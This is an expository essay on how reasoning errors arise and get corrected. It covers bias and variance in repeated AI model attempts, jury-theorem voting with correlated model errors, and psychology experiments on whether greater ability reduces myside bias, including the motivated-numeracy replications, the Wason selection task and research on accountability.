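A reasoner can also attempt the same question several times and compare the answers. How much this helps depends on error-incoherence, the share of the error that is variance, which can rise even as the reasoner improves:

| | Weaker reasoner | Abler reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |
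| Error after averaging 10 attempts | 0.31 | 0.092 |

The more able reasoner makes half as much error as the less able one but is less consistent. Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, so it removes more than half of the more able reasoner's error but less than a quarter of the less able reasoner's. Even with a million attempts, the less able reasoner's error would still be 0.30.

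A rise in error-incoherence can therefore be a good sign, and part of it may be arithmetic. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question many times and is right 60% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, its error is 0.40, its bias² is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.24, so its error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40 = 60%. If it is right 80% of the time, its error-incoherence is 80%. On a single question scored this way, error-incoherence always equals accuracy. The two can differ only across a set of questions. For example, a model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest has an accuracy of 50% but an error-incoherence of 0. Hägele and colleagues, who measured error-incoherence in real models, use the squared score for coding tests but mainly a logarithmic one for multiple-choice questions, and report similar patterns across the different versions.

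Taking the most common answer can do better than averaging. A model that is right 60% of the time on a question will almost certainly give the right answer most often over many attempts. Hägele and colleagues describe a version of the bias-variance split in which bias is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. When the most common answer is wrong, variation reduces error, because the model is right only when it departs from that answer. A vote then discards those correct answers.

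Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places. They told the AI model o4-mini the winning strategy, asked for one move at a time, and took repeated votes on each move. The model completed 76% of the puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, but only 16% with 12. The solution had lengthened only from 143 moves to 168, and if every move were equally hard, the chain formula would predict a fall to 72%. The fall was larger because the model was now wrong more than half the time on a few hard moves, so extra votes confirmed the mistake.

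A reasoner's agreement with itself therefore shows only that its variance is small, and is no external check.

### When a second reasoner helps

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for consulting more people, a theorem about juries voting on a question with two possible answers. If each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and they err independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When members are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% in a group of nine. If members are right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right just 27% of the time.

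The margin of the vote matters as well. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) analyses 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. A majority that narrow is no more reliable than two advisers who agree, because the other twelve votes cancel.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. In a hypothetical example, a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions about diagnoses and gets 20 wrong. A colleague answers the same questions without seeing her answers, and the doctor rechecks her answers wherever they disagree.

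| The colleague | Doctor's 20 errors exposed by disagreement | Share right when both agree |
|---|---|---|
| Errs on 20, independently | 16 | 94% |
| Errs on 30, independently | 14 | 90% |
| Errs on 20, including 16 of the doctor's | 4 | 83% |

Without a colleague, she is right 80% of the time. A less able colleague who errs independently is worth much more to her than an equally able one who trained at the same school and learned the same mistakes. (The less able one also raises more false alarms, disagreeing on 24 of the questions that she got right.)

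*SLMJury* and similar work on AI models extend the averaging formula to cover shared errors. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's combined error as

(variance of one member ÷ K) × [1 + (K − 1) × r]

where K is the number of members and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, this is the ordinary division by K. If r is 1, the panel is no better than one member. In between, the variance can't fall below r times its original value however large the panel grows. This also means that K correlated members are worth only K ÷ [1 + (K − 1) × r] independent ones.

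*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this last formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation where the models erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of the pairs. The answer key is the majority verdict of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be differences in interpretation between the models and those people.

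A panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not show which model was right. Correlated errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since a simple vote also counts the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's.

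A majority vote can still improve accuracy when the voters share some of their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three methods of classifying speakers at council meetings, all built on the same AI model, with accuracies between 84.7% and 86.7%. The majority vote reached 87.7%. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were made by that method alone, and the vote could correct only those. The result from Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle is more encouraging, because different models mostly went wrong on different moves. A second model could therefore have helped where more votes from the first did not.

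How strongly reasoners' errors correlate may depend on their ability. If two people improve by eliminating their individual slips, they are left with the misconceptions they share, so their errors become rarer but more alike. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of AI models also become more alike as the models get larger. The most able reasoners would then be the least useful as checks on one another, even though they make the fewest errors.

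All of these conclusions depend on the catch rate, the noise in judging arguments, the size of the bias and the correlation between reasoners. Those values have to be estimated from questions whose correct answers are known. Kohli needed 100 human verdicts on every pair of sentences to find that nine votes were worth about two independent ones. Nobody can do the same calculation for nine philosophers who agree about free will, because there is no known answer to check theirs against.

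## Experiments on whether abler people are less biased

Psychologists can measure some of the quantities that the models leave unspecified. In a typical experiment, they give people a reasoning test and problems designed to reveal a bias, then compare the biases of high and low scorers on the test.

If greater ability doesn't make people less biased, abler people may favor their own side as much as everyone else does, or they may favor it more. There is fairly good evidence that ability often fails to remove this bias. The claim that ability increases it is more famous, but most attempts to replicate the best-known experiment behind that claim have failed.

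### Biases that shrink with ability and biases that do not

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, ran seven studies and found that many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it, and the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a bad plan because they have already paid for it. They also included framing effects, such as choosing differently when a doctor describes the same treatment by how many patients survive or by how many die.

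In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that abler people were better at avoiding some biases, including belief bias and probability matching. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Probability matching is predicting each outcome as often as it occurs. If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who calls heads every time is right 70% of the time, while someone who calls heads on only 70% of the tosses is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

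Whether ability helps seems to depend on whether the task warns people that their first reaction may mislead them. Tests of belief bias usually give such a warning, because researchers stress beforehand that participants must ignore what they know about the world. For example, participants are asked to assume that everything people smoke is good for the health and that people smoke cigarettes, and then to judge whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health, which it does. Abler people are better at following the instruction to ignore what they know.

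In other experiments, participants get no warning. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version of a question, so nobody can notice that two versions ought to get the same answer. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich's research group says that framing, anchoring and several other classic biases are largely independent of intelligence in this design. Most reasoning outside the laboratory resembles this design, as when a voter hears a policy described in only one way.

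### Myside bias

People show myside bias when they judge evidence and arguments in a way that favors what they already believe. Stanovich and West measured a version of it with a question about cars. They told one group of Americans that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% favored a ban. Another group read that the Ford Explorer was just as dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban, and only 51% thought Germany should impose one. (The crash figure was real, but it was for the Explorer.) Participants above the median in intelligence favored their own country's car as much as those below it.

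The same researchers asked a large group of students about 15 issues on which personal circumstances might bias their beliefs. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The abler students were no less biased than the others on any of the 15 issues.

The psychologist Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues found that greater ability can improve people's reasoning without making it less biased. They asked people to criticize flawed experiments, some of which supported the reader's opinions and some of which contradicted them. Readers with higher verbal ability wrote better criticism of both kinds. But readers tended to be harsher on the experiments that contradicted their opinions, and this difference was just as large among those with higher verbal ability.

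David Perkins had earlier found that more intelligent people produced more arguments about a controversial issue, but that intelligence was much less closely related to how many arguments they produced against their own position. If that held generally, abler people would build a more one-sided case. Toplak and Stanovich later asked people to write arguments both for and against proposals, such as making students pay the full cost of their university education. Most people wrote more arguments for their own side, but the imbalance was unrelated to ability.

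Most of these participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the whole population's, and a narrow range weakens correlations. If ability varied half as much among students as among everyone, a correlation of −0.30 in the population would shrink to about −0.16 among students, under the usual statistical assumptions. Several of the correlations in this research were zero, so the narrow range probably doesn't fully explain why they were so weak. But because of it, these studies provide little evidence about people who would not get into a university.

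### The bias blind spot

People who are equally biased may differ in how biased they think they are. People have a bias blind spot if they think others are more prone to a bias than they are. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, described biases such as stereotyping and self-serving bias to 653 Canadians and Americans. Participants rated how much they and the average respondent showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave themselves an average rating of 4.20 and the average respondent 4.73, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized.

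Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that this blind spot was larger in more sophisticated thinkers. This held for every measure of sophistication they used, including participants' self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. When the researchers tested for the biases themselves, sophistication generally made no difference, so the more sophisticated participants were generally mistaken in thinking themselves less biased than others.

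This result concerns self-knowledge, but journalists have applied it too broadly. A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, criticizes the magazine for presenting the paper as evidence that smart people are more susceptible to biases in general. West and his co-authors claimed only that sophistication does not reduce the blind spot, and they noted that most other biases become weaker with ability. That seems to conflict with the list of biases that Stanovich and West found to be unrelated to ability, though this may be partly because some studies show people one version of a question and others show both.

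Even the narrower result is uncertain. Mandel and colleagues point out that Scopelliti and co-authors (2015) found no relation between the bias blind spot and reported verbal SAT scores, and a small negative one with mathematics scores. These results may differ from those of West's team because Scopelliti's team asked about social biases, such as favoring one's own group, while West's team asked about errors such as base-rate neglect.

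Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is wholly a failure of self-knowledge. Researchers first tell participants that people in general show a certain bias. A participant who believes this has good reason to give the average person a high rating, but has learned nothing specifically about herself. In Mandel and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, while only about half gave themselves one. An able person may simply be better at following what the experimenter has implied.

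### The claim that ability enlarges bias

Taber and Lodge's 2006 study, on which Yudkowsky's essay relies, is an early source of the stronger claim. They let Americans choose which arguments to read about either gun control or affirmative action, and later gave them a fixed set of arguments on the other topic. Participants who had scored highest on a political knowledge quiz tended to finish with more extreme opinions than they had started with. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?* that Taber and Lodge had no standard for how far an unbiased person's opinion would have moved after reading the same arguments.

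In an experiment published in 2013, the legal scholar Dan Kahan gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. He told them that the test measured open-minded thinking, then told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it and others that sceptics do. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid when they had heard that people who accept climate change score higher, and participants on the right did the reverse. The difference was greatest among those who scored highest on the test.

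Surveys seemed to fit this. Democrats and Republicans disagree about how dangerous climate change and fracking are, and the disagreement is often wider among those with more education, scientific knowledge or numerical skill.

Kahan's explanation is that people can benefit from believing what their group believes, even when it is wrong. One citizen's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on crime, so being wrong does her no harm, but if she disagrees with her friends she may lose their trust. The better she reasons, the better she can find support for her group's view. Kahan expects this only on the few questions where people treat an answer as a sign of group membership. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, so he expects able people to use their ability to get that answer right.

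### The motivated numeracy experiment

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested this explanation on 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. They first measured numeracy, the ability and disposition to use numbers correctly, with nine short problems. The average participant solved 3.7.

Each participant then read about an invented study and had to say what its results showed. In one version, researchers had compared cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that did not. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, who later reused the problem, give the figures:

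| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (84%), so cities with a ban were less likely to see crime increase. Two shortcuts wrongly make the ban look harmful: comparing the 223 cities with only the 75 cities with a ban where crime decreased, or with only the 107 cities without a ban where it increased.

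For other participants, the researchers swapped the headings of the two columns. The same numbers now showed that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime increase, while the shortcuts led to the opposite answer. The remaining participants saw the numbers as results for a new skin cream, with the headings in one order or the other. Each person saw only one of the four versions, which all required the same arithmetic and differed only in what the answer meant.

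Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. In the skin-cream versions, participants who scored in the top half on the numeracy test were right 48% of the time, and those in the top tenth were right 75% of the time. In the gun versions, the top tenth were right only 57% of the time.

Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much numeracy helped people on each side. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more likely a person who solved seven of the nine numeracy problems was to be right about the gun data than a person with similar politics who solved three:

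| | Right answer suited their politics | Right answer went against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

The margins of error are 16 to 20 percentage points, so only the advantages in the left column differ clearly from zero. Among less numerate people, those whose politics matched the right answer were 25 points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among more numerate people, the gap was 45 points. In the skin-cream versions, politics made no meaningful difference.

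Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people used their skill selectively. They accepted a shortcut's answer if they liked it, but otherwise looked harder at the numbers and found the mistake. Less numerate people may have been just as reluctant to accept an unwelcome answer, but were less able to discover that it was wrong.

Even if this result is exactly right, more numerate people did not make more errors. Averaging the figures in the table, they were about 27 points more likely to be right when the answer was welcome and 7 points more likely when it was unwelcome. If half of the studies people read have welcome results, greater numeracy prevents about 17 errors in 100. But the errors that remain lean further to one side. Suppose people read many studies, of which half truly favor their side. The share that will seem to favor it is

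50% + (gap between welcome and unwelcome answers ÷ 2)

With the 25-point gap, 62.5% of the studies will seem favorable, compared with 72.5% with the 45-point gap. The more numerate reader would understand more of the individual studies but form a less accurate impression of the evidence as a whole.

The estimate behind that comparison is imprecise. The gap grew by an estimated 20 points, from 25 to 45, with a margin of error of 16 points. Only about a tenth of the participants solved seven or more of the numeracy problems, and about half of those saw gun data. Dividing this half by party and by version leaves roughly 14 people in each group, although the statistical model also uses everyone else's answers.

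### The replications

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one success, six failures and three mixed results among independent attempts to repeat the finding. The success came from Nurse and Grant, who studied Australians' views of the risks of climate change. Persson and colleagues, whose replication was one of the mixed results, tested about 3,000 participants using an analysis plan published in advance. They found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of politics.

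Kahan and Ellen Peters, one of his co-authors, had already replied to such failures in 2017. They argued that the effect concerns ordinary Americans, and that small samples of people who were easy to recruit could miss it. This objection is reasonable, because people who take online surveys for money may differ from the public in both numeracy and partisanship.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet it. They used a panel that recruits Americans by random sampling, and confirmed with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. They had 2,355 participants, more than twice as many as the original experiment. Each participant saw the original numbers applied to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

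Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics, so politics biased their reading of the data. More numerate people were more accurate, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. The estimated difference was 0.002 (P = 0.94), with positive values meaning that numeracy enlarged the bias.

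On gun control, the original topic, the more numerate half was if anything less biased. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by 2 points among the more numerate half. The test of whether numeracy changed the effect was not statistically significant (P = 0.089), so this is weak evidence that ability reduces the bias. Only taxes showed a pattern like the original one, and that result was not significant either (P = 0.069). The two results point in opposite directions, and if numeracy made no difference on any of the five topics, the chance of at least one result this strong would be a little over one in three.

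McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, suggest why numeracy might not affect the bias. In three studies with 2,799 participants, they asked people to interpret data on gun control and examined the reasons people gave for their answers. Participants were again right more often when the data suited their politics, and this advantage was unrelated to their numeracy or to how hard they tried. The additional right answers came from invalid reasoning rather than from finding the correct calculation more often.

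This undermines Kahan's explanation of the bias, which is that people need skill to see that a shortcut is wrong when they dislike its answer. McKenna and Dunning's participants needed only a passable excuse, which people at every level of numeracy can find. Training in statistics didn't reduce the bias.

Yu and Opfer's experiment with 1,000 American adults is harder to interpret. They found no significant evidence that numeracy increased the effect of political identity. In an unplanned analysis, they then replaced party and ideology with each person's prior belief about the particular question. Numeracy then seemed to help people more when the data agreed with their beliefs, both for skin cream and for guns. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs but found no such effect.

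Some patterns in Yu and Opfer's data are reasons not to put much weight on the unplanned result. More numerate participants did better when the right answer was that crime or rashes had increased, but worse when it was that they had decreased. They seem to have leaned toward answering "increased" whatever the topic, which neither motivated reasoning nor ordinary skill predicts. In the skin-cream problem, participants were right 61% of the time when the data contradicted their beliefs and only 37% when the data agreed with them, which is the reverse of the usual bias. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56% when Yu and Opfer drew the proportions as shaded lines of equal length, and this worked regardless of participants' politics.

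Newer studies have used tasks other than the table of numbers, with similar results. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, collected almost 5,000 ratings of news messages from 504 people in Britain. Participants favored messages that suited their views. Those who did well on a test of cognitive reflection favored such messages about as much as others did, and on political topics reflection more likely reduced the bias than increased it.

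*Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (2026) tests whether abler people mislead others more, by using their knowledge of research methods to make bad evidence look sound. In two preregistered experiments, participants communicated about flawed scientific evidence that either agreed or disagreed with their beliefs. Their beliefs biased what they communicated, but participants with greater scientific reasoning ability were no more biased than the rest. The abler participants' accounts were also generally more accurate and more open about the evidence.

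A few of these studies could share an error, since several use the same problem and Tappin and Rand worked on several of them. But the claim that ability increases political bias now rests mainly on an imprecise result that larger samples have not reproduced. The evidence for the 9.3-point bias is stronger. By the arithmetic above, a bias of that size would make evenly balanced evidence seem 55% favorable, whether or not the reader is numerate.

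### The prior-belief objection

Tappin and colleagues raise a more basic objection to much of this research. A person's politics usually go together with what she has read and heard, so a result that offends her politics also tends to contradict what she already believes about the facts. A sound reasoner would be more suspicious of such a result even if she had no political feelings.

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 80% of studies are sound and give the true answer, while the other 20% are worthless and give either answer with equal probability. A reader who follows the rules of probability will then judge a new study as follows:

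| Confidence in a claim beforehand | Chance that a study supporting it is sound | Chance that a study contradicting it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 76% |
| 90% | 88% | 44% |

The more confident reader treats the two studies very differently, even though she only wants the truth. If abler people hold firmer beliefs because they have read more, they will also treat the studies more differently, and an experimenter might mistake this for a stronger bias. Kahan's experiment on the Cognitive Reflection Test is open to this objection because he asked people to judge how valid the test was.

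A person can also doubt a study and still learn from it. The reader who began at 90% thinks the contradicting study is more likely to be worthless than sound, but her confidence in the claim should still fall to 50%. The psychologist Ziva Kunda found something like this in 1987, when she showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more harshly than other people did, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially.

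The objection has less force against the experiment with the table. Kahan and colleagues asked participants what the numbers showed, and whether 75% is less than 84% does not depend on beliefs about guns. Beliefs might still affect how carefully people look. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill and gets an absurd total will add it again, but won't recheck a plausible one. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means that people catch mistakes that lead to surprising results and miss those that lead to expected ones. The original experiment shows a sign of this. Participants of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed that a gun ban went with more crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political views expected such a ban to fail.

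To separate bias from sound use of prior beliefs, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand ran two experiments in which they could calculate what each person ought to conclude. Participants read 16 political statements from fact-checking websites and gave the probability that each was true. After each statement they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, and the researchers told them that this signal was right two times out of three. Later they gave their probabilities again. Somebody who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to

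(0.6 × 2/3) ÷ (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 75%

People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the figure they should have reached. The rank correlation between score and distance from that figure was −0.20 among 492 people in one experiment and −0.18 among 992 people in the other, which used each participant's own estimate of how reliable the signals were. Both correlations were modest, and they were weaker when the researchers measured the distance as a ratio.

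In the experiment with 492 people, low scorers moved too far toward signals that favored the other party and not far enough toward signals that favored their own. High scorers moved less toward the first kind and further toward the second, which brought them closer to the correct figure in both cases. Without the correct figure for comparison, this difference would have looked like ability increasing bias. The larger experiment gave less clear results. Everyone moved too little, and high scorers came closer to the correct figure, but their advantage over low scorers was greater for signals that favored their party. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern broadly fits the theory that ability increases bias, though the high scorers themselves treated the two kinds of signal almost equally.

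They also warn that their statements concerned matters such as wages and health premiums, and that people might respond differently on entrenched issues like gun control. The correct figure also depends on each person's starting belief, so someone who reached 95% through years of biased reading passes this test if they then update perfectly. Calling the starting belief well-founded assumes that the person reasoned well earlier, which the experimenter did not observe.

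### Beliefs that take years to form

Experimenters give everyone the same evidence and collect their answers within the hour. A person who forms a political or religious opinion over twenty years also chooses what to read, whom to talk to, and when to stop looking, and ability could affect any of these choices. In the formal models, someone who searches until he finds a convincing argument can go badly wrong even if he judges every argument without bias. A task with a single table can't test for this because participants don't search for arguments.

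Small biases could also add up. Suppose a reader sees 100 studies, half of which favor her side, and reads them with the 9.3-point bias that Stagnaro and colleagues measured. About 55 will seem favorable and 45 unfavorable, a difference of 9.3 on average. If she starts at even odds and each study doubles the odds of whichever side it seems to support, she will end with odds of 2^9.3, or about 630 to 1, in favor of her side. After only ten studies, her odds would be about 1.9 to 1.

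The figures are artificial, and a real reader would sometimes hear from people who interpret the studies differently. But if abler people read more, they could become more extreme than others without being any more biased about each thing they read. That would reconcile the survey findings with the failed replications. The surveys can't show whether this happens, because they compare different people at one moment. Abler partisans may also disagree more because they know their party's position better.

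Wider disagreement among able people doesn't mean that all of them have become less accurate. When a question has one right answer, ability may move one camp closer to it and the other further away. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, record what they read as well as what they concluded, and choose questions that events later settled, which none of these experiments did.

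## Experiments that let someone else check the reasoning

The people who misread data about gun control worked alone, and nobody questioned their answers. Other experimenters test what difference a check makes. Some give people a problem to solve either alone or with partners to argue with. Others warn only some people that they will have to defend their answer.

### The selection task

The best-known results come from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test this rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

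Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, since a vowel would fit the rule and the rule doesn't cover consonants.

Only about one person in ten solves the puzzle alone. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that groups did far better, and later experiments by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and by Mercier and colleagues (2016) found smaller but still large improvements:

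| | Right alone | Groups right | Groups of five with at least one solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 75% | 38% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% | 38% |
| Mercier and colleagues | 20% | 63% | 67% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the share of people who are right alone. This is how often groups of five would succeed if they needed at least one member who could solve the puzzle alone, and that member always persuaded the others. Groups in the first two studies did better than this, so some probably worked out an answer that no member would have found alone.

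Voting can't explain these results. If each member has a 10% chance of being right, the majority in a group of five is right less than 1% of the time, consistent with the jury theorem. The person with the right answer usually starts in the minority and has to persuade the others.

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that group members don't simply defer to whoever seems cleverest. They report that transcripts show most participants changing their minds only once somebody has convinced them that their first answer was wrong. They add that intelligence has a correlation of only 0.33 with success on the task, so the cleverest member often wouldn't know the answer.

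That correlation can be used to roughly compare ability with discussion. If a tenth of people solve the puzzle alone, then under the usual statistical assumptions, someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence (roughly the top 2%) would solve it about 43% of the time. Groups of ordinary participants had higher success rates than that in all three studies, so on this puzzle, discussion seems to help more than exceptional ability.

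Checks on reasoning can work without conversation. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and participants learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. The researchers credit pooled information and feedback from payoffs. People can see from their payoffs whether they were right, which they cannot learn from a discussion among equally puzzled students.

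### The argumentative theory

Mercier and Sperber try to explain why people fail alone at a puzzle that they can solve by talking. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly for communication, whereas the traditional view is that it exists to help each person correct hasty intuitions and reach better beliefs. A speaker can offer reasons for something that others won't accept on trust, and listeners can test those reasons to avoid being misled.

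A speaker does best by looking for arguments for her own side, and she can start with the first passable one, because her listeners will object if it is too weak. Listeners need to be more careful, since they lose by accepting a bad argument or rejecting a good one. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be biased and lazy when they produce arguments and much more demanding when they judge other people's.

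Someone who thinks alone has the speaker's bias but no listener to object. Mercier and Sperber warn that even a philosopher with great reasoning abilities, working alone, may use them to build "a system of high internal coherence on shaky intuitive foundations". They don't measure whether more able philosophers do this more often.

In research on everyday argument, people found objections more readily to other people's views than to their own, which fits the theory fairly well. When the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people questions such as why children fail at school, they generally didn't anticipate objections to their own explanations. When she and her colleagues asked mock jurors for a verdict and then showed them a different one, nearly all of them could argue against the verdict they were shown.

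### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

People may be right to judge other people's arguments more harshly than their own, because those arguments may be worse. To control for this, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge the same argument both as their own and as someone else's. They gave 237 Americans five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked for a reason for each choice. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from somebody else, and could change their answers.

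On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as a stranger's, and told the participant that she had chosen a different answer. About half (47%) didn't notice the switch. Of these, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, and the share giving the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

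A second experiment, with 174 people, first asked for a quick intuitive answer, so that the researchers could see what writing an argument did on its own. These are the results on the switched problem for participants who missed the switch:

| | Right answers kept or accepted | Wrong answers kept or accepted | Share right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | – | – | 53% |
| After writing an argument for it | 76% | 80% | 43% |
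| After seeing the same argument as a stranger's | 57% | 31% | 64% |

Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers that pass divided by the share of wrong answers that pass. When people tried to justify their own answers, this ratio was 76/80, or 0.95, which is too close to 1 in a group this small to warrant extra confidence. When they took their own arguments for a stranger's, the ratio was 57/31, or about 1.8. The improvement was real but modest, because people also rejected 43% of their good arguments.

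Part of the effect may come from participants sticking with whichever answer they thought was their own. Those who had answered wrongly read that they had chosen the right answer, so they could reject their old argument by keeping that answer. This tendency alone doesn't explain why participants rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones. But those who had answered wrongly may have recognized the right answer when they saw it next to their name, without examining the argument closely.

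The exclusions are a bigger problem for anyone interested in ability. The main analysis of the first experiment left out everyone who said they noticed the switch, which was 64% of those who had answered the problem correctly and 41% of those who had answered wrongly. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about the people who reasoned best. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article with the same title as the paper, also suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention.

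### Objections to the theory

Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi studied a problem in which a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $10 on each sale, or $20 in all, but many people subtract $10 because he paid more to buy the horse back than he had sold it for. People who had answered wrongly didn't change their minds when shown the correct solution unless the explanation dealt with that mistake.

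In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) point out that these participants heard a solution from an experimenter and had no group to argue with. An older study of groups found that people switched to the right answer after a member presented it, but another reportedly found that they did not. Mercier and Sperber accept that a person can be right without being able to explain why, and that it would be a problem for their theory if this happened more often than successful argument.

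Other critics question how much the theory covers. Mascarenhas (2019) argues that it explains one part of human reasoning and does not overturn earlier research on the rest. Mercier and Sperber agree that their claims apply only to giving and judging reasons, not to every inference people make. Reviewers also disagree about the evolutionary account. *Why reason?* (2018) finds it well argued apart from minor complaints, while *The enduring enigma of reason* disputes both that one-sided argument is an adaptation and that reasoning must have evolved to benefit individuals rather than groups. Discussion could improve answers to logic problems whichever side is right about evolution.

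Mercier and Sperber say that evidence of deep bias against unwelcome arguments would count against their theory. They cite an experiment in which people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. They also suggest that a party member may reject an argument in public while privately finding it troubling.

That explanation fits the political numeracy experiments less well, because people in them misread unwelcome data even though they had little reason to perform for anyone. But they had no partner to point out the right calculation, so the experiments didn't test whether a partner would have removed the bias.

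### Having to justify a judgement

Knowing that a check is coming can affect how people reason. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. In an experiment published in 1983, Philip Tetlock gave people evidence from a murder case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first. People who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it showed no such effect. Telling people only after they had read the evidence did not help.

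Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how people reached their judgement, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

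Under other conditions, accountability can do harm. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move toward its view, which takes less effort than thinking the question through. People who have already committed to a position tend to look for reasons they were right. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from advertising agencies, in which accountable managers sometimes emphasized what the people they answered to would accept over what was most accurate. Hall (2015) lists other studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations.

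When Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades, irrelevant details about a student made the predictions less extreme than the useful information warranted. People held accountable for their predictions made this mistake more, apparently because they tried harder to use all the information they had. Greater ability might lead to the same error if it made people better at finding significance in irrelevant details, but the experiment didn't test that.

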